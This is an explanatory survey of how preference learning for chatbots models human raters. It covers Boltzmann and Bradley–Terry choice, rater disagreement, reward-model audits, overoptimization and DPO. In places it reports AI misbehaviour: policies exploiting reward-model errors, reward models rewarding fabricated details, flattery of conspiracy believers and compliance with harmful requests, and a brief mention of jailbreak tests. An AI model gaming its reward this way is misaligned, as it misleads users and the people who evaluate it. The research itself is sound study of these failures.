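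Suppose, for example, that a reward one step later counts for 99 percent as much as a reward now. Adding 9,900 points for entering a position on a map and a 10,000-point penalty for leaving it on the next step then changes nobody's behavior, because the penalty discounted by one step is exactly 9,900 points and the two cancel. An algorithm that assumes a rate of 0.99 can therefore return a reward that includes such terms. If the person's real rate is 0.98, the discounted penalty is only 9,800 points, and entering that position now brings a spurious reward of 100 points. A smaller error in the rate produces an equally large spurious reward if the added terms are larger, and the person's behavior doesn't limit their size.

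Skalse and Abate also prove that the Boltzmann model gives no guarantee against small errors in the observed behavior itself. This is easiest to see when a person is nearly indifferent. If two options differ by 0.001 points, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks the better one 50.025 percent of the time. An observer who measures 49.975 percent instead will infer the opposite preference.

These findings seem to conflict with the linear bound of Hong and colleagues because the two papers make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which excludes the canceling terms in the example above. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because a reward and its double can be far apart on that measure but still rank everything identically.

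The impossibility results, however, concern the worst case, and a real algorithm may never return a reward with enormous canceling terms. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower set of candidate rewards might avoid some of the failures. Chan and colleagues used only 64 candidates in their random environments, which may be why assuming the wrong strength for a bias often did limited harm there. Their large errors came from people whose behavior was nothing like Boltzmann choice, a case where the linear bound guarantees little.

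The discounting problem mostly goes away for chatbots, because a rater who judges a single answer has no later steps to discount. The remaining condition is that people choose the best option most often. A consistent bias toward long answers can violate it.

### Raters who want different things

The formula can also go wrong when every rater is careful and unbiased. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A over B over C, and 40 percent rank them B over C over A. Each rater always answers according to their own ranking. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each row's answer to each column's answer.

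| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, but a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the model always ranks options by the average in the last column. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. The model would rank A first if C were removed, even though C was nobody's first choice.

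B is a reasonable winner, since nobody ranks it last. But the designers never chose this voting rule, and raters can exploit it. If the 60 percent pretended to rank A over C over B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects verdicts but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity, mood or instructions. In their main illustration, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

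Suppose the information wastes the time of 80 percent of customers, a loss of 1 point each, and benefits the other 20 percent by 20 points each. It is worth 3.2 points on average, but it loses 80 percent of comparisons because each rater gets one vote per comparison, however much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that the fitted ranking normally matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same sort of random variation to every option.

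In the three-answer example, the data does reveal the error. The best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so the model predicts that 58 percent of raters will choose B over A, when only 40 percent do. But this check needs many verdicts on the same pair, and in RLHF a pair often gets only one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without giving the model the instructions each rater had followed. From the ranges, they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers. In one version, the share was 89 percent for the helpfulness data alone, 77 percent for the harmlessness data alone, and 53 percent for the two combined. A second version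 gave 63, 53 and 41 percent. The share fell in both versions when the data were combined, but its level differed between versions, so the drop is more informative than the level.

The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In pairs of jailbreak responses that the team collected, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25 percent of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13 percent in the better version, whose accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 points below the ordinary model's. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues count a single rater's random errors as hidden context too, so an auditor can't tell from a wide range alone whether raters disagree or are careless.

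### Testing the raters

All of these formulas assume that a verdict reflects values the rater already has. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold their verdicts, using a method from psychology. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and then had to explain their choice, but the researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time.

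Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers, 20 pairs each. For four of each person's pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object in 182 of the 200 cases, or 91 percent. One of them had picked an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star, but praised the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate when it was shown as their choice.

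The 91 percent figure makes raters look more confused than they probably were. Automated graders, with some manual checking, sorted the justifications as follows.

| Justification | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 9% |
| Matches the answer the person really chose | 34.5% |
| Matches the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

So about a third of the time, raters seem to have remembered their real choice and not complained. The swap also came after they had chosen, so it doesn't show that they would choose differently if asked again. Wu leaves that test to future work. The stronger lesson is that asking raters for their reasons is a poor way to find out why they chose, if a fifth of their justifications defend an answer they had just turned down.

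Checking a reward model's accuracy also does little to reveal unreliable verdicts. When Wu reversed a random 10 percent of the verdicts in a training set, the reward model's accuracy on fresh comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

If people don't fit the formula, one option is to change how they answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports three ways to do this, for the formula that adds up reward and for formulas based on regret or on expected outcomes. The regret and expected-outcome formulas differ when luck is involved. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out at a random exit, and one exit has a sheep on it that carries a 50-point penalty. A clip can therefore end well despite a bad decision. When two clips are compared, the expected-outcome formula favors the one that ended better, while the regret formula favors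 the one with better decisions.

- The researchers showed people the relevant quantity for each clip, such as its total reward. People then followed the intended formula closely. But this requires knowing the reward already, so it only proves that the idea can work.
- They trained people to judge by one formula. This also worked well, but when people had to apply their training to a new task, they failed to follow one of the formulas at all. The researchers suspect fatigue.
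- They changed only the wording of the question, which had significant effects for some formulas in some settings.

The interventions are meant to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. If they work, designers no longer have to guess which quantity raters are judging. But they don't address risk aversion or other irrationality, and the researchers tested them on clips of behavior in sequential tasks, not on chatbot answers.

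### Learning the biases instead of stating them

Researchers can also train a neural network to learn how people turn values into actions, instead of stating a formula. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people who moved around small grids looking for rewards. The simulation included twelve kinds of people: a perfect planner, five with biases such as myopia or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of these six. A network had to learn both how a person planned and which rewards they wanted.

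Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules this out without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues added some. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way on all similar tasks. Then they tried two alternatives:

- For some tasks, the rewards are known. The network first learned how the person plans from 7,000 grids with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.
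- The person is close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and then adjusted its planning and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

Each method's inferred rewards were used to plan a route, and the method's score was the fraction of the maximum true reward that the route collected, averaged over the twelve kinds of people.

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
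|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 80% |
| Learn the biases, with some rewards known | 89% |
| Learn the biases, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learn the biases with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without a starting point, the network predicted people's actions in new grids better than any other method. For the perfect planner, for example, it was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from a perfect planner. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless, so an auditor who judged these methods by how well they predicted behavior would have picked one of the worst at inferring rewards.

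Shah and colleagues describe their findings as mixed because a neural network plans inaccurately. When they replaced it with a nearly exact planning calculation that assumed a near-optimal person, they recovered 98 percent of the maximum reward from the perfect planner, compared with about 87 percent for the learned versions. They conclude that the loss from the network's inaccurate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results are more favorable to learning. The calculation beat the network trained with known rewards on every person without noise, but it did very badly on some of the noisy ones and averaged only 72 percent over all twelve people.

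Knowing some of the rewards has a rough counterpart in RLHF, where developers could measure raters' biases on questions with known answers, such as arithmetic or checkable facts, and then correct for those biases on other questions. This would work only if raters make the same kinds of mistakes on both. Shah and colleagues call their own version of that assumption very strong, since people probably have different biases on different tasks. For example, a rater who is good at spotting wrong sums may still be swayed by a confident tone in dating advice.

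## What does a reward model learn about its raters, and how is it audited?

Developers who train chatbots fit a neural network to raters' verdicts and use it to score new answers. They rarely try to separate the raters' values from their biases, so the network learns both.

A reward model starts out as a language model. A language model converts the numbers in its last layer into probabilities for the next word, while a reward model converts them into a single score. The network learned most of what it encodes about language before it was trained on any rater's judgments.

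A reward model's scores therefore reflect the raters' judgments, the choice formula in the loss, and the language model it is built on (the base model). If a reward model favors confident answers, it helps to know which of these is responsible, because better judgments from raters may not fix a habit that comes from the base model.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 versions of a small reward model on overlapping parts of a dataset, so that each comparison was used to train 20 versions and withheld from 5. They counted a comparison as memorized if the 20 predicted the rater's choice much better than the 5. The models mostly memorized easy comparisons, where raters strongly preferred one answer, even though memorizing would be most useful for hard ones. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley–Terry loss, which still falls a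 little when the gap widens between two scores that are already in the right order, so training keeps widening it.

The same experiment shows that reward models learn facts about a dataset that have nothing to do with quality. One dataset had answers from 21 chatbots, and the reward models' accuracy depended most on which chatbot had written each answer. Raters liked some chatbots better on average, and the reward models responded to those chatbots' style. In the other dataset, the reward models memorized an unusual amount about raters with no more than a secondary education. These raters didn't differ from the rest in English proficiency or choice of topics, but almost all had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

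### What the verdicts contain

Auditors can examine raters' choices before anyone trains a reward model on them. Wu's experiment with swapped answers suggests that raters' explanations of their choices are unreliable, so auditors at this stage look for patterns in the choices instead.

One approach turns the verdicts into written rules. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backward:

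1. A language model sees two answers and the rater's choice, and suggests rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar rules and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining rule to the comparisons, and the algorithm counts how often the rule picks the answer the rater picked.
4. The rules with the best records become the constitution.

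If the rules capture the verdicts, a language model that follows them should reproduce verdicts that were not used to extract them. Findeis and colleagues tested this by reversing every verdict in a set of human comparisons, so that the correct rules would contradict a language model's usual judgment. GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed verdicts on its own and with 66 percent when it followed rules extracted from 65 comparisons. The researchers call such a list of rules, or constitution, a "lossy, non-unique" summary. A different list might fit the verdicts equally well, so a rule that fits may not be the reason for anyone's choice.

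In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such lists down into a few recurring features, finds 32 ways in which the answers in a dataset tend to differ, about four of which apply to any given pair. A language model names each feature, and a regression estimates how it affects the raters' choices when length is held constant.

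This separates what a dataset could measure from what its raters preferred. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, for example, the verdicts can't reveal anything about formality. The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, with results such as these:

| Source of verdicts | Feature of the answer | Change in how often raters choose it |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where visitors vote on chatbot answers | Refuses the request | −31 points |
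| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Community Alignment, a dataset about values | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
| HH-RLHF, a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points |

In the sustainability result, the raters were probably rejecting irrelevant material rather than sustainability itself. Three quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and most of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment. A reward model might still learn to penalize sustainability in answers where it matters.

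Many of the requests that one chatbot refused were harmful, and voters preferred the chatbot that complied. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on these votes chose the safe answer on only 8.9 percent of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25 percent. They then reversed the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2 percent, with no significant loss on the rest of the benchmark. This is strong evidence that those votes caused much of the problem.

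When used to predict the raters' choices, the features achieved 67 percent of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, because this kind of summary of a text is unlikely to encode whether the text is correct. They still found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences as inverse constitutional AI, which did not detect that raters voted against refusals.

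### Scoring every one-word answer

Raters' verdicts can't show how a reward model will score texts unlike the ones the raters compared, so an auditor has to query the model itself. This is easier than questioning a person, because the reward model is a separate network that can score any text as many times as the auditor likes.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten publicly available reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and each model's vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including emoji and bits of computer code.

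Two reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. One gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The other ranked "freedom" first and had mostly code fragments at the bottom. Words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", also scored near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect these words appear disproportionately in answers that raters rejected as unsafe.

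A further search over short strings supports this explanation. For one reward model, strings containing "Jews" were among the lowest-scoring answers both to the question about the greatest thing and to a question about the worst thing. If the model had only associated the group with something bad, these strings should have scored well on the second question. The model seems to penalize any mention of the group.

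The researchers compared the reward models with people using data from a website where visitors choose between pairs of items from Wikipedia. The site had collected 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. The average reward model ordered two random items the same way as the human ranking about 65 percent of the time, and two reward models ordered them the same way about 78 percent of the time. (These percentages are converted from rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.55.) The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the reward models was 320. "Black people" ranked about 200th with the visitors and about 6,600th with the reward models.

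The visitors weren't a representative sample. They also saw pictures and answered a different question, "Which do you rank higher?", so some disagreement with the reward models was inevitable. The differences among the reward models are harder to dismiss, because they all received the same question.

### Values from the base model

Seven of the ten reward models had between 2 and 8 billion weights, and the other three had 27 billion. More interestingly, their developers had started from different base models, some from Meta's open Llama models and others from Google's open Gemma models.

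In the 2025 study, whether two reward models shared a base model explained, on its own, about 27 percent of the variation in how similar their rankings were (R² = 0.27). When the regression also included each reward model's position on a public leaderboard, position accounted for most of the pattern and the base model added only a little. The two effects are hard to separate with only ten reward models, because the three large Gemma models placed 2nd, 3rd and 5th on the leaderboard, and all the Llama models placed between 10th and 20th.

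A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. It used psychologists' word lists for two broad dimensions of value. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". The same ten reward models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about good things and half about bad things.

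For good things, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma reward models did. For bad things, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

The researchers found the same split in the language models themselves, both in the chat versions and in the versions that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. To find the words that most distinguish two language models, they used a score derived from the mathematics of RLHF:

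score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives a word as its answer, and q is the probability that Llama does. The second factor comes from treating Llama as if it were the result of training Gemma on a reward, then inferring that reward. The first factor keeps the score near 0 for words that are very rare in both models, even if one model is a thousand times likelier to give them. A word with a probability of 1 percent in Gemma and 50 percent in Llama scores about 1. "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol.

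In the most direct test, the researchers trained new reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion weights and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same verdicts and training settings for both. The gap in values narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues released for summaries. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

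Two existing reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed widely in their values after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's language abilities, which may also preserve its values. The evidence that these differences carry over to chatbots is indirect, since Christian and colleagues infer it from the top-scoring words. But the training experiment shows that identical verdicts can produce reward models with different values.

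### Searching for biases automatically

A list of words about agency can only reveal biases about agency. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have language models come up with the suspicions too:

1. Several chatbots answer questions on a topic, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model suggests features that high-scoring answers share.
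2. Another language model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average score but the judge usually prefers the version without it.
4. A language model proposes variations on the most promising features, and the cycle repeats.

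They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a major benchmark for reward models. Its developers report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that it outperformed every earlier model they evaluated. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases in 7 of them, of which 10 held up on new questions. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that:

- put three spaces between words, in answers about politics
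- quoted a named official without a source, in answers about events that never happened
- claimed that the chatbot continuously learns from its interactions
- told a believer in a conspiracy theory that their vigilance showed responsible skepticism
- described the mistakes that get people caught, when a user wanted help with unethical behavior.

The triple spaces show why the repeated cycles help. One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, so the language model suggested typos as a feature. Typos lowered the score, and so did the next variation, doubled words, but extra spaces raised it.

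The unsourced quotations led the researchers to suspect that the reward model favors invented details more generally, so they tested this. Adding plausible false details to answers about made-up events raised the score by 2.5 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size predicts that raters would choose the false version about 93 percent of the time, but the judge chose it 16 percent of the time.

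Some of the ten are less obviously faults, such as suggesting a mental health professional to a conspiracy believer if the topic is causing distress. A "bias" here is a disagreement between the reward model and an AI judge, and the judge could be the one that is wrong. The researchers did discard candidates that they themselves didn't consider undesirable. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model contradicted a human preference and the score responds as expected when the feature is changed in either direction.

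Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model to find out what their search might overlook. They adjusted its scores for answers with section headers, bulleted lists or openings such as "Sure", and added random noise. The first step of the search could suggest the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the feature. The exact success rates are uncertain because there were only ten runs per condition, but the limitation makes sense, since a language model can't detect a pattern in answers it isn't given.

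### What an audit can miss

Exhaustive search avoids this limitation only for very short answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token answers. Examining the network's internals doesn't guarantee a complete audit either. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attempt to break a reward model's internal activity into features, and its author acknowledges not finding all those that affect the reward.

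An audit also needs a way to tell a good answer from one that raters merely like. A reward model that perfectly predicted LMArena votes would be accurate by the usual measure and would still favor compliance with harmful requests. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. For grade-school math problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a correct one that a language model had padded to nearly three times the length.

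An older reward model picked the correct answer no more often than chance at normal lengths, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to pick a correct answer once it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. All five reward models they tested preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one.

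They could correct some of these biases without retraining. Let h be the list of numbers in the reward model's last layer. The researchers averaged h over padded answers, subtracted its average over concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents padding, which they then removed:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

The edit reduced biases about length, uncertainty and the order of answers, with little effect on general accuracy. Sycophancy and a preference for particular chatbots' styles were harder to reduce. Fein and colleagues think this is because such features are entangled with quality and with each other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time redirects optimization toward other biases. An audit that tests features separately can therefore approve a correction that makes another bias worse.

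### Why small errors matter

A reward model that is slightly wrong about typical answers can be badly wrong about the answers a policy learns to give. Training favors answers that score high, and an answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Stiennon and colleagues had seen this with human labelers, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it systematically. Human verdicts were too expensive for this, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the raters. Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts, and the researchers optimized against the smaller ones while tracking the gold score. The simplest form of optimization is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed

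gold score = d (a − b d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the policy's usual ones, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = a/(2b), and is back where it started at d = a/b. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose a reward model's score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true value on average, so the gold score would have kept rising. The errors must have been of some other kind, such as errors that are larger for unusual answers.

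Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far the policy may move (on a scale where K corresponds to d²), the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

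The reasoning is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and that distance grows very slowly with more data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1 million increases it by about 22 percent. The rule also implies that developers should let K grow only as fast as log M, since faster growth risks over-optimization. It closely fit experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although these again used a reward model in place of the raters.

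Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes policies trained directly on comparisons.

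## What is left when the reward model or the human rater is taken out?

Policies trained directly on comparisons still over-optimize. The mathematics of direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, suggests that this happens because the policy itself contains an implicit reward model. Other methods replace the human rater with a language model or a computer program that scores the answers. None of these changes entirely removes models of humans from a training method.

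### Direct preference optimization, step by step

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the objective that RLHF already used. The policy should earn a high reward without moving far from a reference policy, usually the model it started from. For a prompt x, the policy π should maximize the average, over its own answers y, of

r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

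where λ sets the price of moving away from the reference. (The paper writes β for this weight, but β already stands for a rater's rationality here.) The best policy has an exact formula:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, we can use its formula to rewrite the objective as

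λ log Z(x) − λ × KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers and λ = 1:

| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Probability after | Log of after/before |
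|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50% | 18% | −1.03 |
| Second | 1 | 30% | 29% | −0.03 |
| Third | 2 | 20% | 53% | 0.97 |

The numbers in the last column are 1 point apart, just as the rewards are. Each is the reward minus 1.03, which is log Z. So anyone who has both sets of probabilities can recover the rewards, apart from an amount that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In general,

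r(x, y) = λ log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x)

With a real language model nobody can compute Z, because the sum runs over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( λ log( π\*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − λ log( π\*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

The last step is to put the policy in training in the place of π\* and adjust its weights until the raters' actual picks are as probable as possible. If the rater picked y⁺ over y⁻, the loss is

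loss = −log σ( λ log( π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − λ log( π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with λ log(π/π_ref), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward, in place of the reward model's score. They prove that the substitution loses nothing in principle, since for any reward that fits the formula, there is a policy that represents it up to a constant for each prompt.

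Each DPO update makes the picked answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the update is proportional to the probability, computed from the implicit rewards, that the rater would have picked the rejected answer instead. That probability is 50 percent at the start and about 12 percent once the picked answer's implicit reward is 2 points higher than the rejected one's. DPO therefore uses a prediction of the rater's verdict at every training step, without a separate network to make it.

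DPO worked well on the Reddit summarization task that Stiennon and colleagues had used. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for reinforcement learning against a reward model. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time. The largest models tested had 6 billion weights.

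DPO has since spread widely because it needs only one training phase and no fresh samples from the policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) reports that both companies and open-source developers use DPO, but still describes RLHF with a separate reward model as the standard approach.

### The verdict predictor inside the policy

DPO keeps the stated choice model and merges the verdict predictor with the policy, which makes an audit harder. Christian and colleagues could give an ordinary reward model every possible one-word answer and read off the scores. After DPO, an auditor has to compute each answer's implicit reward from the ratio of the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to that answer. The auditor can't do this if the developer has released only the finished chatbot. If the chatbot was trained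 further after DPO, the ratio mixes the effects of both stages.

Developers can test and correct a reward model before training a policy against it. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that a DPO implicit reward exists only after training, when the policy already has any biases that reward contains.

An implicit reward also generalizes differently from an ordinary reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found the implicit reward consistently less accurate. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause by training both kinds from the same six language models on the same comparisons. The implicit kind did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test answers, but as well or better when the answers came from a new subject, such as math or code.

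DPO training raises an answer's implicit reward by raising the probability of its particular words, so a paraphrase may gain nothing or even lose reward. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal summary of the whole text, which is similar for two answers that mean the same thing. An auditor of a DPO policy should therefore test several wordings of each answer.

A policy's answers are a poor guide to its implicit reward. Razin and colleagues trained a model on comparisons between correct and incorrect Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point in a network exactly once. On new networks, its implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3 percent of pairs, but when the model wrote routes itself, none were correct. The implicit reward measures how much training changed an answer's probability, and an answer can become a thousand times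 more likely and still be too rare to appear.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines a related problem, in which the reference policy strongly favors the worse of two answers. Suppose the reference policy gives the worse answer 1,000 times as often as the better one, and the better answer is worth 2 points more. At λ = 1, the best policy improves the better answer's odds by a factor of about 7.4, so it still gives the worse answer 135 times as often, even though its implicit rewards rank the two answers correctly.

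Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can learn the wrong ranking even from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. In their example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy initially gives each a third of the time. The policy has a single parameter, and changing it either raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the second, or does the reverse. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, and raters usually prefer the first. DPO fits these comparisons by making the first answer more likely. This makes the second answer, which has the highest reward, less likely, and the average reward ends up lower than before training.

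Reinforcement learning against an accurate reward model would have moved the policy the other way, because the reward model can score the second answer without changing how often the policy gives it. Real language models have billions of weights, so they are much less constrained than this one. But they still have far fewer weights than there are possible answers, and more data doesn't remove the mismatch. Gopalan and colleagues reduced the mismatch by adding adjustable terms to the loss, and the resulting policies matched held-out human preferences better than DPO's did.

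### Loosening the choice formula

DPO depends more heavily on the Bradley–Terry formula than RLHF does in practice. Unanimous verdicts on a pair push the fitted gap in reward toward infinity, and the DPO policy should then never give the losing answer, however large λ is. Verdicts are easily unanimous when there are few of them. If raters prefer one answer 80 percent of the time, there is a 51 percent chance that three verdicts will all favor it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that RLHF is less affected because developers regularize the reward model, so it never fits such verdicts perfectly.

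They propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the reward with a win rate:

r(x, y) = the average of P(y preferred to y′), over answers y′ from a fixed policy

A win rate can't exceed 1, so the penalty always keeps some force. Training on individual comparisons then uses a squared loss:

loss = ( log( π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ) − 1/(2λ) )²

At λ = 0.1, the target gap is 5, so the loss stops widening the gap once training has multiplied the odds of the picked answer over the rejected one by about 148. One version of the training method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO for this reason and because IPO allows cyclic preferences.

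IPO does not assume that choices follow a logistic curve, but it still has a rule for combining raters. It is designed to favor answers with a high average win rate against a fixed policy. In the earlier example, 60 percent of raters rank three answers A over B over C, and 40 percent rank them B over C over A. If the fixed policy gives all three equally often, ranking by average win rate is the same as ranking by Borda count, so IPO favors B, just as a fitted Bradley–Terry model does.

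Nash learning from human feedback gives a different winner. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a network that takes two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

π\* = the policy that maximizes the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

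Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Without a penalty, the solution for the three answers is to always give A, since A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time.

If preferences form a cycle, the solution is a mixture of answers. Munos and colleagues describe three equally common types of people choosing among three answers. Each type strongly prefers one answer to one other and is otherwise indifferent. Overall, two thirds of the time, the second answer beats the first, the first beats the third, and the third beats the second. The Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. If one type became slightly less common than the others, a policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward would give only one answer, and a small change in the population could switch it to another.

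Nash learning thus drops the formula but keeps a learned verdict predictor, which auditors can query separately, though only with pairs of answers. IPO can do without such a predictor when it trains on a fixed dataset. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that IPO reaches the same equilibrium as Nash learning if it trains on fresh pairs from the current policy. People can't judge fresh pairs at every step, so a trained preference model supplies the verdicts.

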